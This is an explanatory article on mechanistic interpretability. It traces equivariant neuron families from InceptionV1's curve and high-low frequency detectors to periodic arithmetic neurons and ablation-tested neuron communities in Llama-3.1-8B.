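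They illustrate this with four early and four late curve detectors, spaced 90° apart. There are 16 connections between them, each a grid of 25 weights, or 400 weights in total. Two detectors can differ in angle by only 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, so under the rule we need only four grids, or 100 weights, and an instruction to rotate them. In general, two families with n evenly spaced members each have n² connections between them but need only n grids.

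Real weights follow the rule only approximately. Olah and colleagues chose these four pairs because their weights were clean and their spacing was even. Rotating a 5-by-5 grid by 90° moves each weight exactly onto another square, but rotating it by 36° puts most of the weights between squares. The network must therefore approximate the rotated pattern even if the underlying algorithm is the same.

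The rule also applies to families that vary in something other than rotation. For example, some neurons respond to one hue in the centre of a patch and the opposite hue around it, and these form families that vary in hue. Between two such families, connections are positive between neurons with the same hue, negative between those with slightly different hues, and close to zero between those with very different hues. A single description of how the weight changes with distance around the colour wheel replaces a list of separate connections.

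### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

If a short set of rules explains the curve detectors, someone who knows the rules should be able to build the detectors without copying the network's weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports an attempt to do this. Olah created the first version, and Cammarata expanded it for the article.

In his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised the finished work in his weekly research review, the Alignment Newsletter. According to Shah, the hand-written network has about 50,000 parameters, which its author set without looking at the originals.

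The program builds shapes in stages. Edge filters at various angles combine into rough line detectors, which combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors. These combine into the final curve detectors. At each stage, the weights are positive along the line or curve that the new neuron should detect. Each stage contains rotated copies of nearly the same neuron, so the program can use one pattern for all of them.

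Cammarata and colleagues measured how both networks responded to drawn curves. The artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This match is stronger evidence for their account of the algorithm than a plausible reading of the weights, because a mistaken account would probably have produced neurons with the wrong tuning curves. But Shah notes that the artificial detectors, unlike the natural ones, were not robust to colours and textures. The rules therefore explain how the network can detect simple drawings of curves, but not everything that makes its detectors work on photographs.

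Shah estimates that equivariance reduces the amount we need to understand by a factor of about 50, which would bring 50,000 parameters down to the equivalent of 1,000. He does not derive the figure, so it is only a rough estimate. It is larger than the tenfold reduction for two families of ten, so it presumably includes other simplifications.

### A family that nobody predicted

Curves may be an easy case, because we already know what a curve is and neuroscientists had found cells that detect them in animals. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) studied a less obvious family, which they found while examining the early layers of InceptionV1. Fifteen neurons in the fourth layer respond to fine detail on one side and smoother patterns on the other. One photograph that excites them shows the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head against a blurred background.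 The neurons can also respond to a change in the level of detail where no object ends.

To measure tuning curves, the researchers generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They varied the angle of the whole image and the ratio between the patterns' frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and the family covered all 360°.

The strongest weights into every detector came from the same two groups of neurons, one for high frequencies and the other for low frequencies. The researchers checked these groups with non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a table of weights as a sum of a few simpler tables. It produced two combinations of input neurons. When shown patterns of a single frequency, one combination responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and the angle of the patterns made little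 difference.

Each high-low frequency detector has positive weights from the high-frequency combination on one side and negative weights on the other. Its weights from the low-frequency combination are reversed. Rotating both patterns of weights gives a detector for a different angle, so we can describe the main connections of all fifteen neurons with these two combinations and a rule for arranging their weights.

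This result may be clean partly because InceptionV1 passes signals between these layers through a small number of channels. However, Schubert and colleagues found similar combinations in other networks without this bottleneck. They also found an input neuron that does not fit the account neatly. It detects a contrast between textures and already has its own spatial structure, yet it seems to contribute as an ordinary high-frequency input.

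The family also helps to explain what the next layer does. One neuron in that layer detects vertical boundaries between objects. It receives strong positive input both from detectors with fine detail on the left and from detectors with fine detail on the right, which shows that it responds to a change across the vertical line, whichever side is more detailed. If we had studied only one of these detectors, we might have thought that the detail had to be on one particular side. Of the 20 fifth-layer neurons most strongly connected to the high-low family, eight help to detect boundaries.

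Schubert and colleagues also found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The preferred angles varied slightly, but each network's family covered the full circle. The family as a whole therefore recurs across networks more than any single neuron with a particular preferred angle does.

### Why symmetry in the data produces families

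Neuron families probably form because many patterns in photographs are equally useful to detect after a transformation such as rotation. Curves at 20° and 110° can both help identify an object, but a neuron that responds only near 20° misses the second curve. Adding a rotated copy of that neuron would let the network use more of the information in the image. If all angles matter about equally, training should tend to produce detectors for all of them.

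Olah and colleagues point out that a network without convolution, trained on images, learns similar edge filters many times at different positions, angles and sizes. A convolutional network reuses its weights across positions, so it rarely needs a separate copy for each one. The copies that remain vary in angle, size and hue, which the architecture does not handle automatically. The visual cortex cannot reuse weights in this way, and *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* describes cortical neurons as performing similar functions at different positions and orientations.

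The families in later layers also fit this explanation. In the middle of InceptionV1, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs become more common. Photographs show dogs facing left and right but seldom upside down, so mirror-image dog detectors are useful, while most of a full set of rotated ones would be wasted.

Olah and colleagues tested a related prediction by training a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, with rotational symmetry built in. Half of its neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to respond in the same way to every orientation. In the same layer where InceptionV1 has its curve detectors, the new network learned its own versions of several families, including curve, boundary and fur detectors. The design guaranteed that there would be rotated copies of something, so their presence means little. But it did not specify what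 they should detect, and the match with InceptionV1's families is a real success for the theory. (The network classified images very badly, since the researchers made no effort to tune it.)

None of this isolates the effect of the data. A direct test would train the same architecture on images with different symmetries, such as a collection in which nearly all curves face one way, and see whether the families changed. Vision transformers are image models with no explicit built-in preference for equivariance. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) notes that their success suggests training data and augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) may contribute significantly to performance. That doesn't establish why any particular family forms.

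### Where the argument weakens

The account of the curve circuit covers only its strongest connections. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. Many small weights can together have a substantial effect, and some may help the original detectors cope with colours and textures. A simplified circuit works on drawn curves, but this does not show that the remaining weights are unimportant.

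Treating the members as copies can also hide differences between them. Olah and colleagues compare a family to a function that appears repeatedly in a computer program, which a reader needs to understand only once. They add that one neuron may have slightly different connections or a small exception. Someone who studied another member and assumed the rest were identical would miss such a difference. Finding the copies also takes work, so a shorter explanation is not necessarily quicker to produce. The OpenAI team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months.

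High-level concepts are the most difficult case. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for dog heads facing left and right, with connections that mirror each other over several layers. The two sets inhibit each other, then feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. When Olah removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. The members of this pair clearly have different roles, and reflection explains how they are related. But as with the dog-snout pairs, there are only two orientations, so there is no tuning curve to predict the response to intermediate views.

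Other related neurons are not linked by any simple transformation of the input. Olah and colleagues mention human and dog versions of the same feature, and versions of a dog-head feature with short and long snouts. Rotating, recolouring or reflecting a picture of a person will not turn it into a picture of a dog, so there is no obvious transformation to use in the equation for equivariance. For a concept such as "car", it is not even clear which other neurons belong in its family. InceptionV1 has a car detector in one layer, but in the next it spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs.

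In his 2021 summary, Shah also asked what equivariance would look like in language, and whether it is common in networks trained on realistic tasks or a special feature of vision. Words have no obvious equivalent of rotation, and large language models have billions of parameters, while the curve circuit has tens of thousands.

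## Do language models contain families of this kind?

Numbers are the obvious place to look for neuron families in a language model, because they come in a fixed order. An experimenter can give a model thousands of sums, record one neuron's activation on each, and plot the activations against the total to get a tuning curve like those of the curve detectors. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild* and found 28 neurons in one layer whose activations rise and fall at regular intervals as the total increases.

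### Choosing the 28 neurons

For every token, each layer of the model adds its output to a running total, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its output weights, a fixed list of 4,096 numbers. Feucht and colleagues first looked for the part of the running total that holds the answer to a problem.

They did this by swapping parts of the list between prompts. Suppose the model is working out which month comes three months after January, and the researchers copy in part of the list from a run on "one month after July". If the model now answers August instead of April, the copied part holds the answer. Distributed alignment search finds a small set of directions, or subspace, for which such swaps work. For addition, swapping 16 directions just after layer 18 produced the expected answer in 96.6% of tests. On questions about months, weekdays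 and hours, the researchers could change either input separately just before the neurons of layer 18 acted, but not cleanly afterwards. This suggests that the model combines the two inputs in layer 18.

They then scored each neuron in that layer by how much of its output falls in the subspace:

ω = (length of the output weights' projection onto the subspace) / (length of the output weights)

A neuron with just two output weights, 3 and 4, would score 3/5 = 0.6 if the subspace were the direction of the first weight. The researchers kept neurons that scored above 0.4. They picked this threshold by eye, and it may have excluded some relevant neurons. The 28 that passed make up 0.2% of the layer. Random output weights would typically score about √(16/4,096) ≈ 0.06, so these neurons scored far above chance. The score does not measure what activates a neuron, so it did not force the 28 to have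 similar tuning curves.

### Six groups of periodic neurons

For each neuron, the researchers averaged the activations over all prompts with the same total. The averages repeat with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, depending on the neuron. Neuron 8409, for example, has a period of 10 and responds both to seven hours after 06:00 (a total of 13) and to seventeen hours after 16:00 (a total of 33).

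The researchers also examined the neurons' outputs. A number's position within a period can be drawn as an angle on a circle, and the cosine and sine of that angle give the point's two coordinates. For every period up to 150, they trained a pair of linear formulas, called Fourier probes, to read the two coordinates of the total from the running list. The two formulas' directions define a plane for that period. Each of the 28 neurons wrote mostly to the plane whose period matched its own tuning curve. This is good evidence for the groups, because the tuning curves come from activations and the planes from a separate analysis of the running list. Clustering the neurons by their output weights alone gave the same groups.

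Neurons in the same group write in different directions on their plane, so the natural parameter for each group is phase, the point in the cycle where a neuron peaks. The 28 neurons therefore look like six small families. But sharing a period is a looser condition than sharing the whole shape of the curve. The period-2 group also has only two members, like the mirror-image dog snouts.

Averaging by total also hides which pairs of numbers a neuron responds to. In Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a fixed function and multiplies the result by the other. On the hours task, one of neuron 8887's two factors is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Six hours after 15:00 and four hours after 17:00 both total 21, but the first meets both conditions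 and the second meets neither. Two neurons could therefore have the same averaged curve and still respond to different pairs.

Seventeen of the 28 neurons split the inputs between their two factors in this way on the hours task. In plain addition, every neuron's factors respond to both numbers.

### Adding up the arrows for 18 + 4

The prompt "four hours after 18:00" shows how a group produces an answer. On the plane for its period, a neuron's output weights form an arrow with a fixed direction. The activation sets the arrow's length, and a negative activation reverses it. The layer adds the arrows, and the sum should point to the angle that encodes 22 on that plane:

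| Period | Remainder of 22 | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 2 | 36° |

If a period-5 group had only two neurons, with arrows pointing to 0° and 90°, activations of −0.81 and 0.59 would make the arrows add up to the point (−0.81, 0.59). This point lies at 144°, the angle for a remainder of 2. The real period-5 group has six neurons. When Feucht and colleagues plotted the activations for this prompt, the neurons with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 contributed strongly in the correct directions, while those with periods of 50 and 100 were almost inactive.

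Several angles together can pick out one number. In small networks trained on remainders, according to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the score for each candidate answer is a sum of cosines, one per frequency, that is highest when the candidate is correct. Applying that rule to the four periods above gives 22 a score of 4, while 21 and 23 each score 1.07. Without period 2, the scores are 3 and 2.07, so the neighbours come much closer. With period 100 alone, 22 would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Long periods separate distant numbers and short periods separate close ones. (The four periods also give 2, 42 and 62 a score of 4. Either the silence of the long-period neurons is itself informative here, or other parts of the model rule these out.)

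How later layers of Llama-3.1-8B read the angles is unknown, but an experiment on the two period-2 neurons is consistent with this account. The first neuron is active when the sum is odd, and the second only when both numbers being added are even. Their output weights point in almost the same direction within the subspace, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, but the second neuron's activations are always negative, so the two neurons' contributions point in opposite directions. When the researchers ablated just this pair, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the correct answer, which have the wrong parity.

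### Removing the 28, or keeping only them

The researchers also ablated all 28 neurons, ran a keep-only test and tried reversing the sign of every activation. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, with the amount added limited to one cycle for months, weekdays and hours:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
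| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |

The keep-only test leaves the other layers working as usual, so the 86% for addition means that these 28 neurons can do most of what layer 18 contributes, but not that they can add by themselves. Without these neurons, the model still does much better than chance, so other neurons must carry some information about the total. Reversing the neurons' signs does more damage than removing them because it rotates each group's arrow by 180°. On the period-10 plane, for example, the arrow for 22 would then point to numbers ending in 7.

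These tests treat the 28 neurons as one set, so they show that the set matters but not what each group contributes. The experiment on the parity pair is more useful here, because removing that one group produces the specific error its period predicts.

### The same neurons for months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues found that the model works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the base-10 periods above, and later converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway round a circle of twelve, although earlier research had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle.

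The best evidence comes from swapping the answer subspace between tasks. Copying it from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt tended to make the model output 14. Such swaps produced the predicted total in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were too high by exactly 100) and never produced a month. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February. Even when the model gets a question wrong, as with twenty months after October, a swap often makes it output the correct total, here 30. In those cases, the error must come from converting the total to a month.

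The tasks also share neurons. Applying the same 0.4 threshold to the other tasks selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28 for addition. The neurons that months and weekdays do not use have long periods, which makes sense because the totals are small. The set also matters when the question is worded differently. For instance, removing it lowers accuracy on a reworded weekday question from 95% to 50%.

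This partly answers Shah's question about equivariance in language, because adding to a number corresponds to rotating an image for the curve detectors. Adding 1 to either number turns the period-10 arrow by 36° and the period-5 arrow by 72°, whether the number stands for a month, an hour or just itself.

### Frequency groups in small networks

Much cleaner families appear in small networks trained only on modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some number p. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a network with 512 neurons on this task with p = 23. After training, each neuron's input weights followed a cosine wave with a single frequency and its own phase φ, and its output weights followed a wave with the same frequency and a phase of 2φ. The neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies.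 The waves were nearly identical in size, and the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle. Neurons that share a frequency therefore come very close to the strict variant of a family, with equal gains and evenly spaced preferred values.

The mathematics shows why the network needs the whole group. It is simplest if each neuron squares its total input, as He and colleagues assume in their theory, although the network they trained used the function that turns negative totals into zero. Let the two numbers be x and y, and let w = 2πk/p for frequency k. The neuron's activation is then

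[cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ)]² = [1 + cos(w(x − y))] × [1 + cos(w(x + y) + 2φ)]

Multiplying the second bracket by the output weight for a candidate answer c, which is cos(wc + 2φ), gives three terms:

cos(wc + 2φ) + ½ cos(w(x + y − c)) + ½ cos(w(x + y + c) + 4φ)

The middle term is highest when c is the correct answer, and it is the same for every neuron with that frequency. The other two terms depend on the neuron's phase, and they make a single neuron's output mostly noise. When the phases are evenly spaced, these two terms cancel in the sum over the family, so the sum is highest at the correct answer.

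The first bracket, 1 + cos(w(x − y)), does not cancel, and it produces smaller false peaks at 2x and 2y. For 18 + 4 with p = 23, adding all 11 frequencies with equal weight gives the correct answer, 22, a score of 10.5. The false peaks at 13 and 8 (the remainders of 2x = 36 and 2y = 8) each score 4.75, and every other candidate scores −1. The network can still pick the correct answer because it scores well above the false peaks.

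Researchers knew this arrangement was possible before anyone had explained how it forms in training. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives an exact solution for the weights, with phases chosen so that the waves reinforce one another at the correct answer. Trained networks don't always match this solution exactly. In the networks that *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines, input and output weights share a dominant frequency in about 96% of neurons, but some neurons have no clear periodic structure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the set of frequencies also depends on the architecture, since one-layer networks without attention use every available frequency, while one-layer transformers use substantially fewer.

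Like these networks, Llama-3.1-8B has groups of neurons that share a period, but it learned from general text and its periods suit decimal numbers. It is also poor at explicit modular arithmetic, including with moduli 7, 12 and 24. The small networks show that training can produce nearly perfect families when the task has an exact symmetry. This makes the groups in Llama-3.1-8B more believable, but it can't establish that they work the same way.

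### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) explain arithmetic in language models with simple rules instead of waves. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argue that models answer by combining many neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the numbers and raises the probability of some answers. They call the collection a bag of heuristics. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is most active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of answers in that range.

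To find such neurons, they swapped in activations from unrelated problems and measured how much each neuron affected the answer. They kept the top 200 in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 for each of the four operations. They then compared every neuron with a list of rules, such as "the first operand is between 0 and 50" or "the result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5". If 1,000 problems fit a rule, for example, they took the 1,000 problems with the neuron's highest scores and counted how many also fit the rule. If more than 60% did, they labelled the neuron with that rule. This method labelled 91% of the neurons, and a neuron could receive several labels.

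That percentage is weaker evidence than the ablations, because there are many rules and the threshold is easy to meet. Removing all the neurons with a given label lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons whose rules a problem satisfies lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules it does not satisfy.

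The labels also seem to be stable. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the method to three Llama-3 models, using arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They found a core of important neurons that was common to all three formats and consistently kept the same types of label. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Since the successful run had already solved the problem, this shows that the neurons carry information about the answer, but it doesn't show how they compute it.

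### Rival accounts or different grain?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into two camps, one that finds algorithms in language models and one that finds heuristics. Many of the heuristic labels, however, translate directly into tuning curves:

| Label | As a tuning curve |
|---|---|
| The result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 | Period 5, peak at 2 |
| An operand ends in 8 | Period 10, peak at 8 |
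| The result is between 150 and 180 | A single bump, or the crest of a long wave |
| The two operands are equal | A peak at zero along the difference between them |

All neurons labeled "remainder after division by 5" form a candidate family, with the remainder as the parameter. Neurons labeled with ranges of the same width form another. Each member of a family has its own heuristic, but the whole group can be described by the period or width its members share.

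The labels lose some information because they depend only on the problems that excite a neuron most. A smooth wave and a series of isolated spikes can therefore receive the same label. A single response can also receive several labels. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 has three: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with 5 as the tens digit. The ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259, so all three labels may describe a single bump. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rules themselves and that the model may use other abstractions.

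The accounts differ more over how the neurons combine. In the bag of heuristics, many neurons independently raise the scores of plausible answers. In the account by Feucht and colleagues, the neurons of one period jointly set an angle, which later layers then use. Most of the ablations don't distinguish between the two, since both predict errors when we remove neurons that respond to the problem. The experiments on months are more informative, because they show that the neurons in layer 18 help the model reach February through the intermediate value 14, so these neurons cannot simply be raising the score of the final answer.

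But later layers may work more like a bag of heuristics, with neurons such as 9208 turning a representation of the total into scores for particular numbers. There is evidence of a similar division in GPT-J, an older language model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that layers 14 to 18 mainly build a representation of the total from the two operands, while layers 19 to 27 mainly use it to produce the answer. They fitted each important neuron's input with a combination of straight lines and cosine waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real values with the fitted ones kept about 75% of the performance.

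Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, although they suspected that it uses the identity

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

The neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that read one input with each factor could compute products of this kind. Together they would then implement a single algorithm, even though each neuron looks like a simple rule. This explanation is incomplete, because the split appears on the hours task but not in plain addition, where the identity would be just as useful.

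The two accounts therefore seem compatible for periodic neurons in the middle layers, where they describe similar behaviour at different levels of detail. They are not interchangeable for every neuron, since one of the labelled subtraction neurons responds to results divisible by 8, and 8 is not one of the six periods in layer 18. A direct comparison would involve applying the heuristic labels to the 28 neurons, then fitting waves to the 3,200 labelled ones and counting how many fall into groups with a common period.

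### Beyond arithmetic

Feucht and colleagues caution that their detailed mechanism may not exist in models other than Llama-3.1-8B. The results from GPT-J make periodic neurons in other models likely, but they do not establish the same separate groups, because the fit combines several periods for each neuron. How a model divides text into tokens also matters. Llama-3.1-8B treats every number up to 999 as one token, but Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately and must combine them in additional steps.

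A bigger limitation is that arithmetic has an unusually clean variable. Everyone agrees on the order of the numbers and the distance between them, and a researcher can test every combination. Weekdays also have a fixed order, but it is less clear how to number them. The swaps between weekdays and addition worked best when Monday counted as 5 instead of 1, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, and the researchers could not fully explain either numbering. The neuron types that recur across separately trained GPT-2 models are even harder to place on a scale, since several of them are defined by topic or grammar and have no natural order.

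## Do neurons that work together also respond alike?

The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B contribute to the same answers, and those with the same period also have similar tuning curves. But either property can occur without the other, so a method that finds neurons working together may not find families. Two invented pairs of neurons illustrate the two cases.

Neurons can work together without responding alike. Suppose neuron A tracks how long a bracket has been open, with an activation of 1 after five words, 2 after ten and 3 after fifteen. Neuron B has an activation of 3 whenever a bracket is open. The model closes the bracket once the two activations add up to 6, which happens after fifteen words. If either neuron were removed, the total at that point would be only 3. The two neurons work together, but A's tuning curve slopes upward while B's is flat.

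Suppose neuron C responds to numbers ending in 2 and neuron D to numbers ending in 7. Their tuning curves are identical apart from a shift of five, so they belong to one family. But no single number activates both, so they never contribute to the same prediction when a prompt contains only one number.

To learn how working together relates to response shape in a real model, we need groups of neurons chosen only because they work together. Shilov and colleagues ran the largest search for such groups, using ten million prompts and Llama-3.1-8B.

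### Which neurons influenced a prediction?

For each prompt, the search starts with the token the model considers most likely to come next, ŷ. The attribution of a neuron with activation h is

a = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|

The derivative is the rate at which the log probability of ŷ changes as the neuron's activation changes. If the activation is 2 and the rate is 0.3, the attribution is 0.6. This estimates how much the log probability would change if the activation fell to zero, assuming the rate stayed constant. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that lowers the log probability can score as highly as one that raises it.

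Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons per prompt. They left out the last two layers because influence there seemed to be spread over more neurons. As a check, they ranked the neurons of layer 18 by their average attribution on addition prompts, and the top 40 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons.

### From shared prompts to communities

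The next step is to count how often each pair of neurons appears in the top five of their layers on the same prompt. Raw counts are misleading because two neurons that often appear will share many prompts by chance. Shilov and colleagues therefore convert each count to a z-score, which measures how far it exceeds the count we would expect from the two neurons' separate frequencies. A common form of this score is

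z = (n_ij − n_i n_j / N) / √(n_i n_j / N)

where N is the number of prompts, n_i and n_j are the numbers on which each neuron appears, and n_ij is the number they share. Suppose two neurons each appear on 1 million of 10 million prompts. We would expect them to share 100,000, so if they share 100,500, the score is only 1.6. Two rare neurons that each appear on 1,000 prompts should share 0.1 on average. If they share five, the score is about 15. The search links two neurons only if they share at least five prompts and have a z-score of at least 8, so it would link the rare pair and not the common one.

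The result is a graph in which each link's weight is a z-score. To divide the graph into communities, Shilov and colleagues look for the partition with the highest value of

Q = Σ [e_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2]

The sum runs over communities, e_c is the total weight of the links inside community c, and n_c is its number of neurons. The term n_c(n_c − 1)/2 is the number of pairs in the community. The objective subtracts γ for each pair, so a community adds to the sum only if its total link weight exceeds γ times its number of pairs. *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov, 2011) introduced this objective and showed that two groups should stay separate when the average weight between them is below γ.

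For example, suppose two pairs of neurons each have an internal link of weight 300, and four links of weight 50 connect the pairs. With γ = 32, a single community of four scores 800 − 6 × 32 = 608, while two communities of two score 600 − 2 × 32 = 536, so the pairs merge. With γ = 64, the scores are 416 and 472, so the pairs stay separate. With γ = 512, the neurons within each pair also separate.

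Checking every partition of a large graph is impossible, so the search uses the Leiden algorithm. It moves neurons between communities while this improves the score, refines the communities, then treats each refined group as a single point and repeats the process. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, designed the refinement step because the older Louvain algorithm sometimes returned communities whose parts had no links to each other. Leiden guarantees that every community is connected, but two neurons can still share a community without a direct link, because both work with a third.

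No single γ suits every group, so Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at six values (32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024), pooled the communities and kept those with up to 128 neurons. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

### Testing whether a community matters

Appearing together on many prompts doesn't show that a group of neurons controls a prediction. Shilov and colleagues tested this on held-out prompts by ablating neurons at the last token and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p and the new probabilities q:

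D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, and the result is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. If the intact model is certain of one token and the altered model gives it a probability of 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the altered model gives it 0.82, the divergence is 0.2.

Each community C faces three tests within a set of layers S, which can be some or all of the layers it spans:

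| Test | Neurons set to zero | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The members of C in S | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | Everything in S except C and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | Everything in S except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

In symbols, if p is the intact model's distribution, the three quantities are

Nec = D_KL(p ‖ p without C in S)

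Suff = D_KL(p ‖ p with only C and the always-on neurons in S)

LayerNec = D_KL(p ‖ p with only the always-on neurons in S)

Requiring the layers to be necessary keeps a group of neurons from passing the sufficiency test trivially. If a set of layers barely affects the prediction for a prompt, we can remove nearly all of its neurons without changing that prediction, so any group we keep will look sufficient.

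A community that passes all three tests is necessary and sufficient only in a limited sense, because the tests leave the other layers running, along with attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them ended with the article "an", which shows that the community is specific to "an". To measure how often it matters when "an" appears, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. They examined six of the community's neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

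Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, the same as if a word predicted with certainty had fallen to a probability of 0.7%. The intact model gave its top word an average probability of 0.57, and removing the neurons changed that probability by an average of 0.42. For instance, after "Diagnostic services play an", the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing.

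In the keep-only test, the researchers kept these six neurons and four always-on neurons out of the 86,016 in the six layers. The median KL divergence was 0.053. Keeping only the four always-on neurons gave a median of 3.15, so those four could not have produced the low divergence alone.

Removing six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers. One plausible explanation is that the other neurons favour words that would fit the sentence if the article were not "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

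The six neurons made little difference on some prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an", where the rest of the model can predict "example" from the phrase.

### A group can be necessary when no member is

Shilov and colleagues then took 100 prompts on which the "an" group had passed the tests and tried all 64 subsets of its members. The always-on neurons stayed active throughout, while the other neurons in the six layers remained ablated. Since each layer contains one member, we can identify the members by layer:

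| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference because the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", since several neurons contribute to the same result.

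Testing neurons one at a time can miss a group that works together. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to a word's score, and the score must exceed 3 for the model to choose that word. Removing any one neuron leaves 4, so no single neuron appears necessary. Removing all three leaves 0, so the group is necessary. Any two of the neurons are sufficient, so the smallest sufficient group is not unique.

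Other communities have much less redundancy. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. After a passage about malware disguised as Delta.exe, the intact model repeats "Delta", but without these neurons it predicts "location". Removing one neuron in layer 23 raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. We therefore can't tell whether individual neurons are necessary from knowing only that their community is.

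*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports redundancy in a language model whose units perform explicit logical operations. Disabling the output of one unit that distinguishes function words from content words changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.001. The paper attributes this to many units carrying the same feature, and recommends ablating the feature's direction to remove the feature from all of them at once.

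Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested redundancy on two-step questions. One asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model must identify Simba as the main character before it can reach the answer, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in each of three small language models and replaced their activations with those from a question that asks only who the main character is. The models then favoured Simba over Scar. Tests of all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons showed that four were enough to cause this change in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

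Across the three models, replacing all 12 activations changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident of the original answer, presumably because a smaller change in activations was enough. These are pilot results, with at most 11 questions per model, but they agree with the "an" experiment that a group's neurons need not all be necessary.

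### What does setting a neuron to zero remove?

Yavuz also found a problem with zero ablation, which Shilov and colleagues use in all three tests. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital over a wrong one by 27%. Replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relied on rather than information about a particular country.

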